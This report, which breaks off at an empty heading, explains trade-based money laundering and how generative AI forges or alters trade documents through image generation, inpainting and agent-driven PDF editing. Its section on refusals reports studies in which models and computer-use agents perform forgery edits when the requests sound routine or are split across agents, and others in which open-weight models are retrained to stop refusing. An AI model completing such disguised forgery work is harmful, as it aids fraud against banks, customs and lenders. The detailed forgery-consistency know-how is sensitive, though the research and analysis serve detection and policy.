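# Generative AI and trade-based money laundering through forged documents

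## How trade documents are used to launder money

Trade-based money laundering is the use of trade transactions to disguise criminal proceeds and move their value. Suppose a drug trafficker wants to get $150,000 out of a country. Carrying cash risks a search at the border, and a plain bank transfer may prompt the bank to ask what it is for. But a company under the trafficker's control can buy goods from abroad and overpay by $150,000, so the transfer appears to be payment for the goods. Launderers usually misstate the price, quantity, quality or existence of the goods, and they do so in documents because customs officers and bankers mostly read paperwork and seldom see cargo. Generative AI, software that produces text and images on request, can now fabricate or alter these documents cheaply.

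In 2006, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, identified trade as one of the three main ways organised criminals move money to hide its origin. The other two are the financial system and the physical transport of cash.

### Four crimes, one set of papers

*Trade-Based Money Laundering* (2020), by FATF and the Egmont Group, a network of national financial intelligence units, defines the term by intent. The launderer's aim is to move money, and trade is the means, often along with false invoices and customs offences. Other offenders use the same documents for other purposes, and discussions of "trade fraud" often don't distinguish between them.

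Trade finance fraud deceives a lender. Banks lend against invoices and shipping papers, so a trader short of cash can invent a sale and borrow against it. The trade journalist Staheli describes a company director who used 81 fictitious invoices for instant noodles to obtain over $95 million in loans from five Singapore banks. The director was trying to get money from the banks, not to launder money already in hand.

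Customs fraud cheats a government of duty. The U.S. Treasury's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* cites charges against an Indonesian jewellery company. Its staff allegedly shipped goods through Jordan, which has a free trade agreement with the United States, and declared them as made in Jordan. The alleged scheme evaded more than $86 million in duties on $1.2 billion of imports.

Sanctions evaders hide a forbidden party, place or cargo. *Shutting Fraudsters out of Trade* (2023), from ICC Germany, the German arm of the International Chamber of Commerce, describes fraudsters who hide where a cargo came from by faking the position signal that a ship broadcasts and falsifying the commercial documents.

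It is useful to distinguish these offences because offenders misstate prices in different ways. An importer dodging duty wants a low value on the invoice, while a borrower wants a high one. A launderer may want either, depending on which way value needs to move, so a customs check designed to catch undervalued goods will miss an overpriced shipment. One person may commit several of these offences. The director with the noodle invoices had spent most of a decade shipping luxury goods to a department store in North Korea, and turned to the banks when that buyer fell behind on payments.

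### One shipment, from order to payment

An importer might order 5,000 mixer taps at $20 each, $100,000 in all, from a manufacturer abroad. The manufacturer packs the taps into a container and prepares an invoice and a packing list. A freight forwarder, a firm that arranges transport, books space on a ship. The carrier takes charge of the container and issues a bill of lading. If the duty depends on where the taps come from, someone must also certify their origin. At the destination, a customs broker files an import declaration for the importer. The importer hands over the bill of lading to collect the container, and pays the manufacturer at whatever time they agreed. These papers make up the document set, and they should agree with one another.

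| Document | Who issues it | Who reads it | What the reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase order or contract | Buyer and seller | The two companies, their auditors, sometimes a lender | Whether later papers match it |
| Commercial invoice (the seller's bill, and customs' evidence of value) | Seller | Buyer, forwarder, broker, customs, some banks | Arithmetic, names, the code for the goods; the price, if the reader has prices to compare |
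| Packing list | Seller | Buyer, forwarder, customs | Counts and weights against the other papers |
| Bill of lading (the carrier's receipt for the cargo) | Carrier or its agent | Buyer, customs, some banks | Ship, ports and dates against shipping records; authenticity, by asking the carrier |
| Certificate of origin | Chamber of commerce or government office; under some rules the exporter | Customs in the importing country | Stamp and reference number, by asking the issuer |
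| Customs declaration | Importer or exporter, usually through a broker | Customs | The invoice behind it; the goods, in the few containers that officers open |

A bill of lading is a receipt for the goods and evidence of the contract of carriage. Unlike the other documents, it is also a document of title when negotiable, so its lawful holder can claim the goods. Lenders therefore care about it far more than they do about a packing list.

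The bill of lading also comes from a third party, the carrier. The seller writes the commercial invoice alone, in no standard format, so a dishonest seller can issue an authentic invoice with a false price. But falsifying a bill of lading takes a forger or a corrupt carrier, unless the only lie is about what is in the container. When the shipper has packed and sealed the container, the carrier generally copies the shipper's own description. Forged documents, which do not come from their supposed issuer, call for quite different defences from untrue ones, which do come from that issuer but misdescribe the trade.

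Of the parties in the table who read the documents, only customs has the power to open the container, and it rarely does. The U.S. Treasury notes that American customs relies on importers' own statements of value and tariff status to collect duty. Governments told FATF and the Egmont Group that their customs services struggled to check more than a fraction of shipments.

### How a false price moves money

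If the importer and the manufacturer work together for the trafficker, they can use over-invoicing to move the trafficker's money to the manufacturer. The taps are still worth $100,000, but the manufacturer invoices them at $50 each, or $250,000 in all. The importer, whose account by now holds the trafficker's takings, pays in full. The importer can recover $100,000 by reselling the taps at a fair price. The remaining $150,000 has passed to the manufacturer disguised as payment for goods, and the manufacturer's books record it as sales revenue, with a contract and a shipping record to explain it.

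The documents are consistent with one another, and the packing list and bill of lading correctly show 5,000 taps. Only the price is wrong, and a reader can see that only by knowing what such taps cost. Some mixer taps do sell for $50, so launderers favour goods with wide price margins. They also favour goods that customs finds hard to examine.

At a 5% tariff, over-invoicing raises the importer's duty from $5,000 to $12,500, so moving the $150,000 costs an extra $7,500, before any tax on the seller's inflated profit. But a customs service focused on collecting revenue has little reason to object when an importer overpays duty.

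Under-invoicing moves value from seller to buyer. *Combatting Trade Based Money Laundering* (2017), by a working group of the Bankers Association for Finance and Trade, gives the example of an exporter who ships 10,000 phones worth $100 each and invoices them at $30. The importer pays $300,000 for $1 million worth of phones, resells them at the normal retail price and keeps $700,000 more than if the invoice had been accurate.

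In multiple invoicing, the parties state the correct price but use the papers for one genuine shipment to justify several payments, preferably through different banks, none of which can see what the others have paid. Three payments of $100,000 for one $100,000 load of taps move an extra $200,000, and a price check on any of the three invoices would find nothing wrong. In misdescription, the seller misstates what the goods are, for example by shipping cheap zinc taps and invoicing them as solid brass. Sellers can also misstate the quantity, and in the extreme case, called a phantom shipment, they ship nothing. Criminals combine these methods. FATF and the Egmont Group describe networks that first send real goods, to look legitimate or to test customs, and then reuse the paperwork for shipments that do not exist.

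Misstating price or quantity normally depends on collusion, since an honest importer would not pay $250,000 for $100,000 worth of taps. But some trade-based laundering needs no false description of the goods. In a case from the same report, investigators in France, Belgium and the Netherlands found a network, suspected of laundering about €400 million, that bought real potatoes and onions and exported them to real companies in North Africa. The customers were told to pay their invoices into accounts that drug traffickers controlled. The papers contained no false prices or quantities, so better forgery detection would not catch such a scheme. It is hard to say how common these schemes are.

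### Who sees the documents

How much a bank sees depends on how the buyer pays. Under a letter of credit, the buyer's bank promises to pay the seller once the seller presents documents that match agreed terms. After shipping the goods, the seller gives a bank the invoice, bill of lading and any other documents the letter requires. Experienced staff compare them, often by hand, to find discrepancies. Under the International Chamber of Commerce's rules for these transactions, "Banks deal with documents and not with goods". In a looser arrangement called documentary collection, the seller's bank forwards the documents to the buyer's bank against payment, and neither bank necessarily verifies them. Both arrangements are considered documentary trade.

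In open account trade, the seller ships first and the buyer pays later by ordinary transfer, typically within 30 to 90 days. The bank gets the names of the payer and payee, their account numbers and perhaps a note such as "invoice 1234". BAFT points out that a bank often cannot tell from this that the payment is for trade. Lenders that finance open account sales may see invoices, but most such sales involve no lender.

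In 2017 BAFT put documentary trade at about 20% of the total and open account at about 80%. It took the figure from guidance it wrote with the International Chamber of Commerce and the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks. FATF and Egmont Group cited the Wolfsberg Group for the same 80% in 2020, and the trade-press site Trade Treasury Payments was still publishing it in 2026. Because the figure has not changed in nine years, it looks more like a convention than a measurement. The rough proportion is probably right, but the figure is not reliable enough for more precise uses.

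BAFT argues that regulators aim most of their trade-related laundering checks at documentary trade, which it calculates makes up only 0.1% of the value of all payments, compared with roughly 0.5% for trade as a whole. Bankers have an interest in lighter checks, however, and BAFT concedes that there is little data on which kind of trade launderers use more. The opposing view comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. Basquill reports in *Trade-based money laundering* that the GAO warned in 2021 that seeing more documents does not by itself lower the risk, because banks pay based on what the documents say, and the more they have to review, the more likely a false one is to get through. Both points can hold, since documents give a bank a chance to notice something suspicious but also give a forger a way to deceive it.

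In open account trade, documents matter mainly at customs, in audits and when a bank asks questions. Banks ask when a payment instruction is unclear, when a sanctions filter stops a transfer, or when a later review finds an odd pattern. A New Zealand case described by FATF and the Egmont Group shows how little it can take to satisfy them. Fruit exporters there received about $1.5 million over 18 months from Eastern European accounts in the names of shell companies, which exist on paper but do no real business. The exporters had shipped real fruit to South-East Asia but could not explain why shell companies were paying for it. The banks had been given invoices for "ceramic tiles" sold to a company in Eastern Europe, forged solely to answer their queries and signed in the name of a manager who did not exist.

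### How much of it there is

Nobody knows how much money is laundered through trade. The GAO concluded in 2020 that the worldwide amount is likely substantial but that specific estimates are not available. Bank reports are little help because banks see so little of the activity. BAFT found that trade-based laundering accounted for under 1% of the suspicious activity reports that American institutions filed between March 2012 and the end of 2016. Its share of the dollar value may be much larger. Trade Treasury Payments cites a finding by Cleareye.ai, which sells document-checking software to banks, that trade-based schemes made up 2% of fentanyl-related reports in 2024 and 42% of their dollar value. That value is the amount banks found suspicious, which may or may not be laundered money.

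Most of the very large figures in circulation come from mirror statistics, which compare one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports of the same goods. Global Financial Integrity's *Trade-related Illicit Financial Flows in Developing Asia* (2026) uses this method to estimate gaps of $1.69 trillion for the region in 2022, up from $824 billion in 2013. The research group cautions that the gaps are risk indicators and do not measure criminal proceeds, since differences in valuation, timing and the recording of trading partners also produce them. But in its own commentary the group treats the gaps as money lost, for instance when it describes a quarter of Philippine trade as never having properly entered the financial system. Even where a gap reflects false invoicing, the motive may be to evade tax or capital controls.

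Mirror statistics also err in the other direction, by missing careful launderers who use the same false invoice in both countries. If the taps leave one country and enter the other on the same $250,000 invoice, the two sets of records match and the gap is zero.

The claim that up to 1% of trade finance deals may be fraudulent is usually attributed to the International Chamber of Commerce's UK arm. It concerns fraud on lenders, so it would not measure laundering even if it were sound. The 1% began as an assumption. According to GTR's *ICC UK urges action on digitisation in “wake-up call” over fraud*, the original 2022 paper, which ICC UK wrote with the fraud-prevention company MonetaGo, reasoned that if even 1% of a $5 trillion market were susceptible to fraud, and if 10% of those deals led to losses, the cost would be $5 billion a year. In the second edition, ICC Germany acknowledged that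 the calculation is hypothetical and that there are no public data on the total cost. Assuming 5% instead of 10% would be equally arbitrary and would halve the estimate to $2.5 billion. The supporting evidence is the $6–7 billion that lenders had at stake in Hin Leong, Agritrade and other failed companies in Singapore, but that is one cluster of collapses, and a lender's exposure to a failed company is not the same as its loss to fraud.

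By 2026, Trade Treasury Payments was reporting, without the earlier conditions, an estimate that up to 1% of transactions, worth over $50 billion, are potentially fraudulent. According to the same article, trade finance supports $25 trillion of transactions a year, 1% of which would be $250 billion. The size of the market is as uncertain as the percentage, and the Asian Development Bank noted in its 2025 survey of trade finance providers that it remains unknown.

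## How generative AI makes and alters trade documents

Launderers forged trade papers long before generative AI existed. The invoices for "ceramic tiles" that satisfied the New Zealand banks could be made with only a word processor. AI matters more for papers that should come from someone else, such as a carrier's bill of lading, because imitating another firm's document used to take skill with image-editing software. A forger with no genuine document can now have an image model generate a complete one. A forger with a scan of a genuine document can use inpainting, in which the model replaces one small region of the image, such as the part showing an amount. A forger with the original PDF can have an AI agent, a model that operates software step by step, rewrite the text inside the file, which researchers call native PDF editing.

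### Drawing a whole document

An image model can now draw a whole document from a description alone. In 2024 GARP, a professional association of risk managers, reported that models could make a portrait, a signature or the texture of crumpled paper, but not a complete document from one request. Fixing one wrong element usually meant generating everything again, which introduced new inconsistencies. The following year OpenAI built image generation into its GPT-4o model, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new image model makes document forgery much easier* reproduced fake bank transfers, university degrees and medical prescriptions that a user had made with it.

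Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GPT4o-Receipt*, used OpenAI's models to generate 935 pictures of shop receipts from 159 categories of merchant. Receipts are not trade documents, but like invoices they list items, prices, tax and a total. The pictures were generated whole, so they contained no edited region for an examiner to find. However, some changed abruptly from blurred at the top to sharp below, some gave addresses such as "Anytown, USA", and many contained arithmetic errors. OpenAI also labels such pictures as AI-made, though a forger may be able to remove the label.

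Ren, who co-wrote several studies of AI-forged documents, works at Scam.ai, a company that sells tools for detecting them and so benefits if forgeries seem hard to detect. But *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026), a different group's paper on detecting fake images, supports the view that visual flaws are becoming less common. It describes pictures from OpenAI's later GPT-Image-2 as more coherent than those of earlier models, with cleaner textures and fewer of the small defects that detectors look for.

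### Why the totals do not add up

An image model draws an invoice's total as a picture of text, without calculating it from the figures above. On an invoice for 5,000 taps at $20 each, it might put the correct total of $100,000, or just as easily a plausible but wrong one such as $108,500.

Zhang and colleagues had a language model write the text of each receipt, asking it for correct item totals, a subtotal, tax at 8.25% and a final total. They then told an image model to draw a photograph of a receipt with exactly that text. The pictures still contained subtotals that did not equal the sum of the items and tax that did not match the rate. The researchers attribute these errors to the drawing stage, where the model handles digits as visual patterns. Some may have started earlier, since the paper notes that language models of that generation also made arithmetic mistakes. No step in the process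 used ordinary software to calculate the totals.

A forger can avoid wrong totals by using software that calculates the figures before it produces the page. Spreadsheets and invoicing programs work this way. A language model that can run code can also do the arithmetic and then lay out the page as a PDF, without an image model drawing any digits. A wrong total is therefore evidence of how someone made the document, but a forger who calculates the figures first will not leave that evidence.

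The finding is also limited to one model, GPT-Image-1. According to *GPT Image 2 Turns Images into Reasoning Artifacts*, an online summary of the newer model's features, GPT-Image-2 plans an image and checks its output before showing it. This second-hand account does not establish that the totals in GPT-Image-2's documents add up, but it is a good reason not to assume that the newer model has the same error rate.

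### Replacing one field in a picture

Inpainting alters a small part of an image of a genuine document and leaves the rest unchanged. In *AIForge-Doc*, Wu, Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2026) used it to change a single numeric field in each of 4,061 receipts and forms in nine languages. An edit took under a second and cost about $0.01. The altered field covered a median of 0.9% of the image, so the letterhead, paper texture and any signature remained authentic. Changing the date on a scanned certificate of origin this way would leave the chamber of commerce's real stamp in place.

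Older forgeries often show a seam around the pasted area, or patches copied from elsewhere on the page. Inpainting leaves no obvious marks of that kind, because the model generates new pixels to match the surrounding ones. Any trace it leaves is statistical, and a person looking at the page is unlikely to see it.

In early 2026, the technique did not work reliably with every tool. The researchers tried seven tools and rejected five. One produced convincing digits but the wrong number, another printed its own instructions onto the document, and others produced blurred or mismatched text. In 320 trials, no output from a rejected tool met the researchers' standard. Models have improved since, so the share of usable tools is probably higher now.

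Changing a single field can also contradict the rest of the page. If a forger raises the total on the tap invoice from $100,000 to $250,000, the line above it still lists 5,000 taps at $20. The forger also has to change the unit price, the line amount and, if the invoice gives one, the total in words. The researchers picked replacement values at random, ignoring the other figures, so many of their forged receipts presumably contain figures that don't add up. Changing a date or reference number doesn't create this problem within the page, though it may contradict another document.

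### Rewriting the PDF file

Many trade documents never exist on paper. A seller's accounting software or a carrier's website produces a PDF, and someone emails it. These PDFs usually store text as characters with a font and a position, so a suitable program can change the words without redrawing the page. The new text is as sharp as the old and fits the issuer's layout.

Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, had AI coding agents alter 47 genuine PDFs, including bank statements, pay stubs and tax forms, that had been issued to one consenting person. The agents used an editing tool built by the researchers to replace that person's identity with those of three invented loan applicants. The final batch contained 134 of the 141 possible forgeries. Each kept the issuer's fonts and page layout, and the real amounts, dates and balances.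 The researchers then gave the files to loan professionals, whose written comments never identified an edit from its appearance.

None of these files was a trade document, though an emailed invoice is technically similar. A bigger limitation is that the agents changed only names, addresses and identifying numbers. That would be enough to hide a forbidden buyer, but to overstate a price, an agent would also have to change amounts and keep the arithmetic right, which the study did not test.

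The same group had earlier measured the editing ability itself in *Agents That Edit Documents* (September 2026). Its benchmark, AgentForge-Bench, checks whether an agent has actually altered the PDF instead of relying on the agent's report. Ren and colleagues cite it as establishing that coding agents can make requested edits to real financial PDFs. The skill also has ordinary uses, since office workers want agents that can update a contract or correct an address without breaking the formatting.

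Most traces of a PDF edit are in the file's data and don't show on the page. *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* (2026) proposes comparing a suspect file's fonts, metadata (the hidden record of which program made the file, and when), internal objects and revision history with those of genuine files from the same issuer. An editing program may add a font that the issuer never uses, or record its own name as the producer. Some programs save a change by adding it to the end of the file, which leaves the earlier version in place.

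These signs need careful interpretation, because a legitimate digital signature also creates a new revision and a forger can restore the original metadata. AI agents can also leave identifying text behind. In the loan study, the real holder's name was still in the bookmarks of some pay stubs, and two filenames contained identifying remnants. Printing the file would remove all of this evidence, which matters because trade still uses a lot of paper documents.

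### Making a whole set agree

Each forged document must be internally consistent and also agree with the others in the set, which supposedly come from different firms. Suppose the packing list for the taps shows 250 cartons of 20, at 32 kg each. The bill of lading should then show 250 cartons and 8,000 kg, and spell the buyer's name as the invoice does. The container number should match wherever it appears. The loading date has to fall after the factory finished the goods and before the ship left. If the sale includes insurance, the insured value should be based on the invoice, so a false price has to carry over into the insurance certificate.

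This kind of work is harder for agents than editing a page. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark of ordinary office editing, grades its tasks by difficulty, from a single edit at the lowest level to reconciling information from several documents at the highest.

Each loan file had passed the researchers' checks individually, but 23 of the 132 that reviewers returned contained an account or identity number that did not match another in the same file. Another 78 had mismatches only with other files in the applicant's package, and the researchers found no contradiction in the remaining 31. They knowingly left the mismatches in, and they point out that a more careful process could have prevented them. The figures therefore describe an uncorrected first attempt, which may be what a hurried forger would send but is not the best that agents can do.

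The difficulty of keeping forged documents consistent with each other depends on whether the forger alters genuine papers or invents a shipment. Someone altering a genuine set has to find every place where the old fact appears. Someone inventing a phantom shipment can set the quantity, weight, price and parties once and fill in every document from that record, much as export software does for honest sellers. Consistency within the set is therefore probably a modest obstacle for invented shipments. Making the papers agree with facts outside the forger's control, such as where the ship was on the loading date, is much harder.

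The last digit of a shipping container's number is a check digit, calculated from the characters before it. An image model that draws a plausible-looking number will get this digit wrong about nine times in ten. Software that calculates the digit always avoids this error.

### Do missing security features matter for trade papers?

Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, tested a range of publicly available image models on identity cards and similar documents. The models drew cards from scratch, placed clean templates into realistic photographs, swapped portraits and added text. The results looked plausible at a glance but failed on inspection. Fine background patterns were smoothed or simplified, tiny security text was unreadable, and portraits that should have looked laser-engraved looked like digital photos. The models also damaged parts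 of the card that they were supposed to leave alone. Vinogradov concludes that people may be overestimating the risk of forgeries good enough to survive forensic examination.

Vinogradov's result is one author's expert judgement on selected examples, without success rates, and it covers models used without modification. It also concerns documents that governments design to be hard to copy, such as passports, which are made of special materials and printed by methods that leave their own textures. A commercial invoice is typically a plain PDF in whatever layout the seller likes, with no security features for the model to get wrong and often no standard template for the reader to compare it with. The result therefore offers almost no reassurance about invoices and packing lists.

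This argument is stronger for documents that change hands as physical originals, such as a paper bill of lading or a certificate of origin with a stamp or handwritten signature. A printout of an AI-made image would have to convince someone who handles it and knows how a genuine document feels. However, customs brokers and banks' compliance staff often work from scans, and Vinogradov warns that low resolution, blur and compression hide the details that reveal a forgery. Wu and colleagues also showed that single fields can be changed without damaging the surrounding areas.

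Vinogradov also examined underground services that sell fake documents. One of them, OnlyFake, advertised identity documents made with "neural networks", and media reports described its products passing checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. Vinogradov thinks OnlyFake probably relied mainly on ready-made templates, with AI at most filling in portraits or backgrounds. Samples from a second service, VerifTools, contained traces of standard image-editing software. If Vinogradov is right, AI has contributed less to document fraud so far than the advertising implies, and fairly crude forgeries were getting through because the checks were weak. A trade forger can also work from a template, using a single genuine bill of lading to copy the carrier's layout.

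### Whether models refuse

Companies that run AI models train them to refuse harmful requests, but requests to forge documents are hard to recognize because they look ordinary. Exporters routinely correct invoices, so a model that refused to edit any invoice would be useless to them. An instruction to change a price reads the same whether the new price is true or false.

Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How Firm Are AI Models' Ethical Boundaries?*, asked 15 models to raise the income shown on a pay stub, using three phrasings and repeating each ten times per model. The tools were simulated, so no file changed, and the researchers recorded whether a model issued the command to edit. Across 445 usable trials, models issued it 14% of the time when the phrasing made a dishonest purpose plain and 66% when the request sounded most routine. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra issued it in none of ten trials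 with the first phrasing and in all ten with the second. Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Opus and Meta's Muse Spark never issued it under any phrasing.

The test shows that the same model can refuse a change and then make it, depending on how much the user discloses. It does not reliably rank the models' ethics. The file's contents marked it as a placeholder test document, and some models cited the marking as their reason for going ahead. Correcting a misprinted pay stub is legitimate, so some of the edits may have been appropriate and some of the refusals excessive. Ten trials are also few, and the researchers calculate that a model that made no edits in ten could still have a true edit rate of up to about 28%.

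In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested computer-use agents, which operate a desktop by looking at the screen and clicking. They built 300 tasks in which the user's instruction sounds harmless and the harm appears only in the surroundings or the result. Nineteen of the tasks involve fraud and forgery, including with invoices. The open-source agents never explicitly refused any of the 300 tasks, and two of them, both from the EvoCUA family, completed the harmful action in every forgery task.

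Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus did better, but still caused harm in 62% and 40%, respectively, of the tasks in the group that includes forgery. Those figures are somewhat harsh, since the researchers ran each task three times and counted it as harmful if any run caused harm. Anthropic has since replaced both models. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to be openly malicious, the success rate fell substantially.

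Claude 4.5 Sonnet carried out harmful actions in 73% of tasks when working alone and in 92.7% as part of a multi-agent system, where one model divides the job and others do the pieces. Ding and colleagues found that the separate pieces no longer revealed the overall purpose. Forging a set of trade documents can be split up in much the same way, since a changed weight on one document and a changed date on another look like clerical corrections.

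In the inpainting study, one provider's safety filter blocked 83 requests, mostly on receipts with real business addresses and registration numbers or on forms with government content. The filter apparently reacted to the documents' content rather than the forgery, since the researchers altered numbers on every document they sent. Another provider completed all the blocked requests.

Open-weight models weaken these safeguards further. Their developers publish the models' internal parameters, or weights, so anyone can run them on a private computer, where no company can see the requests or close the account. These models can still refuse requests. In the pay-stub test, models from DeepSeek and GLM, whose developers have generally published their weights, made the edit only under the most routine phrasing, while a Llama model made it in eight of ten trials even with the dishonest purpose stated.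 But anyone with the weights can retrain a model until it stops refusing, and GARP reported in 2024 that criminals were doing this.

The two open-weight Stable Diffusion models that Wu and colleagues tried in early 2026 could not replace a number legibly. That limits inpainting, but native PDF editing does not need an image model. An AI agent can do it by running an editing program, and so can a patient forger.

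## What cheaper forgery changes in the costs and returns

AI models reduce the money, time and skill needed to forge trade documents, though a patient person with an editing program could already do most of what the models do to them. Whether this leads to more laundering depends on what else a scheme needs and how often it fails.

### A model of one shipment

Suppose a launderer uses false documents to move an amount V, such as the $150,000 hidden in the price of the taps. If nobody notices, the launderer gains m on each dollar moved, for example as a fee from the trafficker. The documents cost c whether or not the scheme works. With probability p someone detects it, and the launderer loses L, which might include legal costs and the company and bank account behind the shipment. The expected profit is

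(1 − p)mV − c − pL

and it is above zero only when V is larger than

(c + pL) ÷ ((1 − p)m)

This second expression gives the smallest amount worth moving. Suppose the gain is 10 cents per dollar, the chance of detection is 5%, and the loss on detection is $50,000. If a forger charges $2,000 for the documents, the launderer has to cover $4,500, which is the forger's fee plus an expected loss of $2,500. The launderer expects to earn 9.5 cents on each dollar, so the smallest amount worth moving is $4,500 divided by 0.095, or about $47,400. The table gives the result for other values of c and p.

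| Cost of documents (c) | Chance of detection (p) | Smallest amount worth moving |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 5% | about $47,400 |
| $20 | 5% | about $26,500 |
| $20 | 15% | about $88,500 |
| $2,000 | 15% | about $111,800 |

Cutting the cost of the documents from $2,000 to $20 lowers the threshold by 44%. But a rise in the chance of detection from 5% to about 8.6% would cancel the saving, because on a transfer of $47,400 each extra percentage point of risk costs the launderer about $550. If the chance of detection rose to 15%, the threshold would end up well above where it started.

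For the same reason, the quality of AI forgeries may matter more than their price. Suppose $20 used to buy a crude set of documents that checks caught 15% of the time, and now buys one they catch 5% of the time. The threshold falls from $88,500 to $26,500, about three times the drop from cheaper documents alone.

Nobody knows the real value of p. In *Chicago plays key role as DOJ trade fraud crackdown tops $1 billion*, Buganski (2026) reported that the U.S. Justice Department's Trade Fraud Task Force had passed $1 billion in less than a year. This figure combines recoveries, penalties, forfeitures and the losses alleged in public charges, which means much of it is not money recovered. Working out p would also require knowing how much fraud the task force missed.

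The model leaves out seizure of the money itself. If the launderer also had to repay the full amount moved, the first two thresholds would roughly double, to $100,000 and $56,000. No amount would be worth moving if the chance of detection were above about 9%. This version overstates the launderer's losses if investigators arrive after the money has gone, or if the trafficker bears the loss.

### Small schemes, repeated attempts and queries

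Cheaper forgery saves $1,980 on documents whatever the amount moved, so it matters most to people moving small sums. Someone moving $40,000 goes from an expected loss of $700 to an expected profit of $1,280. For the $150,000 in the tap example, expected profit rises from $9,750 to $11,730. For $1.5 million, it rises by about 1.4%.

A launderer with $1 million could split it into twenty shipments of $50,000, each less conspicuous. If a set of forged documents costs $2,000, the expected profit from splitting is just $5,000, against $90,500 for a single shipment. At $20 a set, splitting yields $44,600. A single large shipment is still more profitable unless the chance of detecting each small one falls from 5% to below about 0.65%. If it stayed at 5% and the shipments were independent, there would be a 64% chance of at least one being detected.

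The model assumes that every detection costs the full L, but a failed forgery sometimes costs almost nothing, because a lender may turn down a suspicious invoice without reporting it. In that case the number of attempts depends mainly on the price of each. If one forged application in a hundred succeeds, a fraudster who makes a hundred has a 63% chance of at least one success. Those hundred attempts cost $200,000 at $2,000 per set of documents, but only $2,000 at $20 per set. Forgers may even learn what to fix, because the International Chamber of Commerce's rules require a bank that refuses documents under a letter of credit to list each discrepancy, and the seller may correct and resubmit them before the deadline.

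Cheaper forgery also makes it easier to answer a bank's queries. In the New Zealand case, forged tile invoices were enough to satisfy the banks. A more careful bank might ask for the contract, the packing list and an explanation of why the buyer and the goods are in different countries. The launderer would then have a few days to produce papers that agree with what the bank already holds, perhaps in a foreign language. A language model can draft them in minutes. The main benefit to the launderer is a lower p, since an unanswered query gives a bank good reason to report its customer.

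Answering a bank's queries quickly with forgeries can also expose a launderer. FATF's *Horizon Scan*, a December 2025 paper on AI and deepfakes, describes a bank that noticed unusual volumes, timings and amounts in a company's transactions and asked for photographs of its premises. The bank's software found that the backgrounds closely resembled those in a counterfeit from another customer, whom the bank already considered high risk. FATF does not say whether AI made the photographs, but a forger who reuses the same templates or prompts to answer many queries runs the same risk.

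### The inputs that stay scarce

Documents are only one of the things a scheme needs. The trade finance lawyer Bhinder (2026), in *Beyond fake invoices*, points out that inventing a trade from nothing means building an entire fictitious supply chain, with a seller, a buyer, a vessel, and cargo movements between them that hold up when someone checks.

The seller and buyer need registered companies with bank accounts, and ideally some trading history. Suppose setting up a company and account costs $20,000 and they last for ten shipments, which adds $2,000 to the cost of each. Cutting the price of documents from $2,000 to $20 then lowers the threshold from $68,400 to $47,600, a fall of 30%, compared with 44% when setup costs are left out. If banks close the account after two shipments, the saving on documents matters even less. However, a company that survives can be used many times. *Customs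 Bust ₹31.48 Crore International Import Fraud Racket* (Sharma) describes an Indian customs case over walnuts with a false origin, in which one front entity was used for 43 import entries.

AI may also make bank accounts cheaper to obtain. FATF describes criminals who combined details from stolen identity documents with their own to open bank accounts and get past facial recognition. The misuse cases Anthropic (2025) investigated include an AI-powered service for creating synthetic identities. Bank accounts are therefore probably becoming easier to get, though an account in a new name still lacks the trading history that makes a large payment look normal.

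Freight thieves often steal an account instead of creating one. Insurance Journal's *Man Charged in Organized Cargo Theft of Snow Crab, Blueberries, Cologne* (2026) reports charges against a New York man who allegedly conspired to use the hacked email accounts of real trucking companies to book loads and then sell the goods. The FBI (2026) describes thieves who get into carriers' systems through phishing, accept shipments in the carrier's name and give the drivers altered bills of lading. Altering the bill is the easy part, and the hacked account is more useful because the thief can reply when a shipper emails the carrier to check a booking.

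Schemes that move real goods also have costs that AI does not affect, because someone has to buy, ship and sell the goods. In the tap example, over-invoicing added $7,500 to the importer's duty, nearly four times what the model's forger charged for the documents.

A carrier or agent willing to issue a false bill of lading protects a scheme better than any other input. A bank that asks the issuer about such a bill may well be told that it is genuine, whereas the same check would expose even a perfect AI forgery. The International Maritime Bureau, a part of the International Chamber of Commerce that investigates suspicious shipping documents for banks, considers false bills from willing issuers increasingly common. According to GTR's *Banks warned over "collusion" in trade documents fraud*, the Bureau often finds the importer, exporter and freight forwarder working together. Many port agents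 will issue a bill that hides rust or dents on a steel cargo so that the seller can get paid under a letter of credit. Cuckney (2025), an assistant director of the Bureau, adds in *Invisible cargo, visible risk* that large trading houses with their own shipping arms can issue their own documents.

### Forgery was already cheap

The price of forgery may never have deterred many launderers. OnlyFake, a site that advertised identity documents made with "neural networks", gives some idea of earlier prices. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*, the site generated more than 10,000 fake identity documents between about 2021 and 2024, and its creator agreed to forfeit $1.2 million in proceeds. That is at most about $120 per document, and customers could buy packages of up to 1,000 at a discount. Physical forgeries were also inexpensive. The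 U.S. Department of Justice (2026) described a California man who sold counterfeit identification to would-be delivery drivers for $250.

If a set of trade documents already cost $120, cutting the price to $20 would lower the model's threshold only from $27,600 to $26,500.

Many fraudsters also avoid forgery. Bhinder argues that recycling a real invoice is easier than inventing a trade and harder to catch, because nearly everything in the invoice is true. A trader can present an invoice that the buyer has already paid as still due, or use one cargo to support several loans. Bhinder writes that none of this needs "sophisticated forgery rings". The article is sponsored content, but its claims are consistent with the methods in the first section, where a dishonest seller could write a false invoice at no cost.

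I don't think this settles the matter, because the price of one identity card is a poor guide to the price of a full set of trade papers.

Six papers at $250 each would cost $1,500, not far from the $2,000 in the model, and they would have to be consistent with one another. Forgery also takes knowledge, which the price doesn't include. The New Zealand Customs Service prosecuted a man who posed as a freight forwarder or customs broker and changed the shippers, weights and goods descriptions on legitimate shipping documents. He had worked in the supply chain industry for more than 20 years and presumably knew which details mattered. FATF cites an observation by Europol, the EU's police agency, that off-the-shelf AI tools let low-skilled offenders do things that used to take expertise. Cheap forgery therefore probably changes little for an established trader with a company and a cooperative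 freight agent, and more for a newcomer who needs to imitate other firms' papers.

### Warnings and counts

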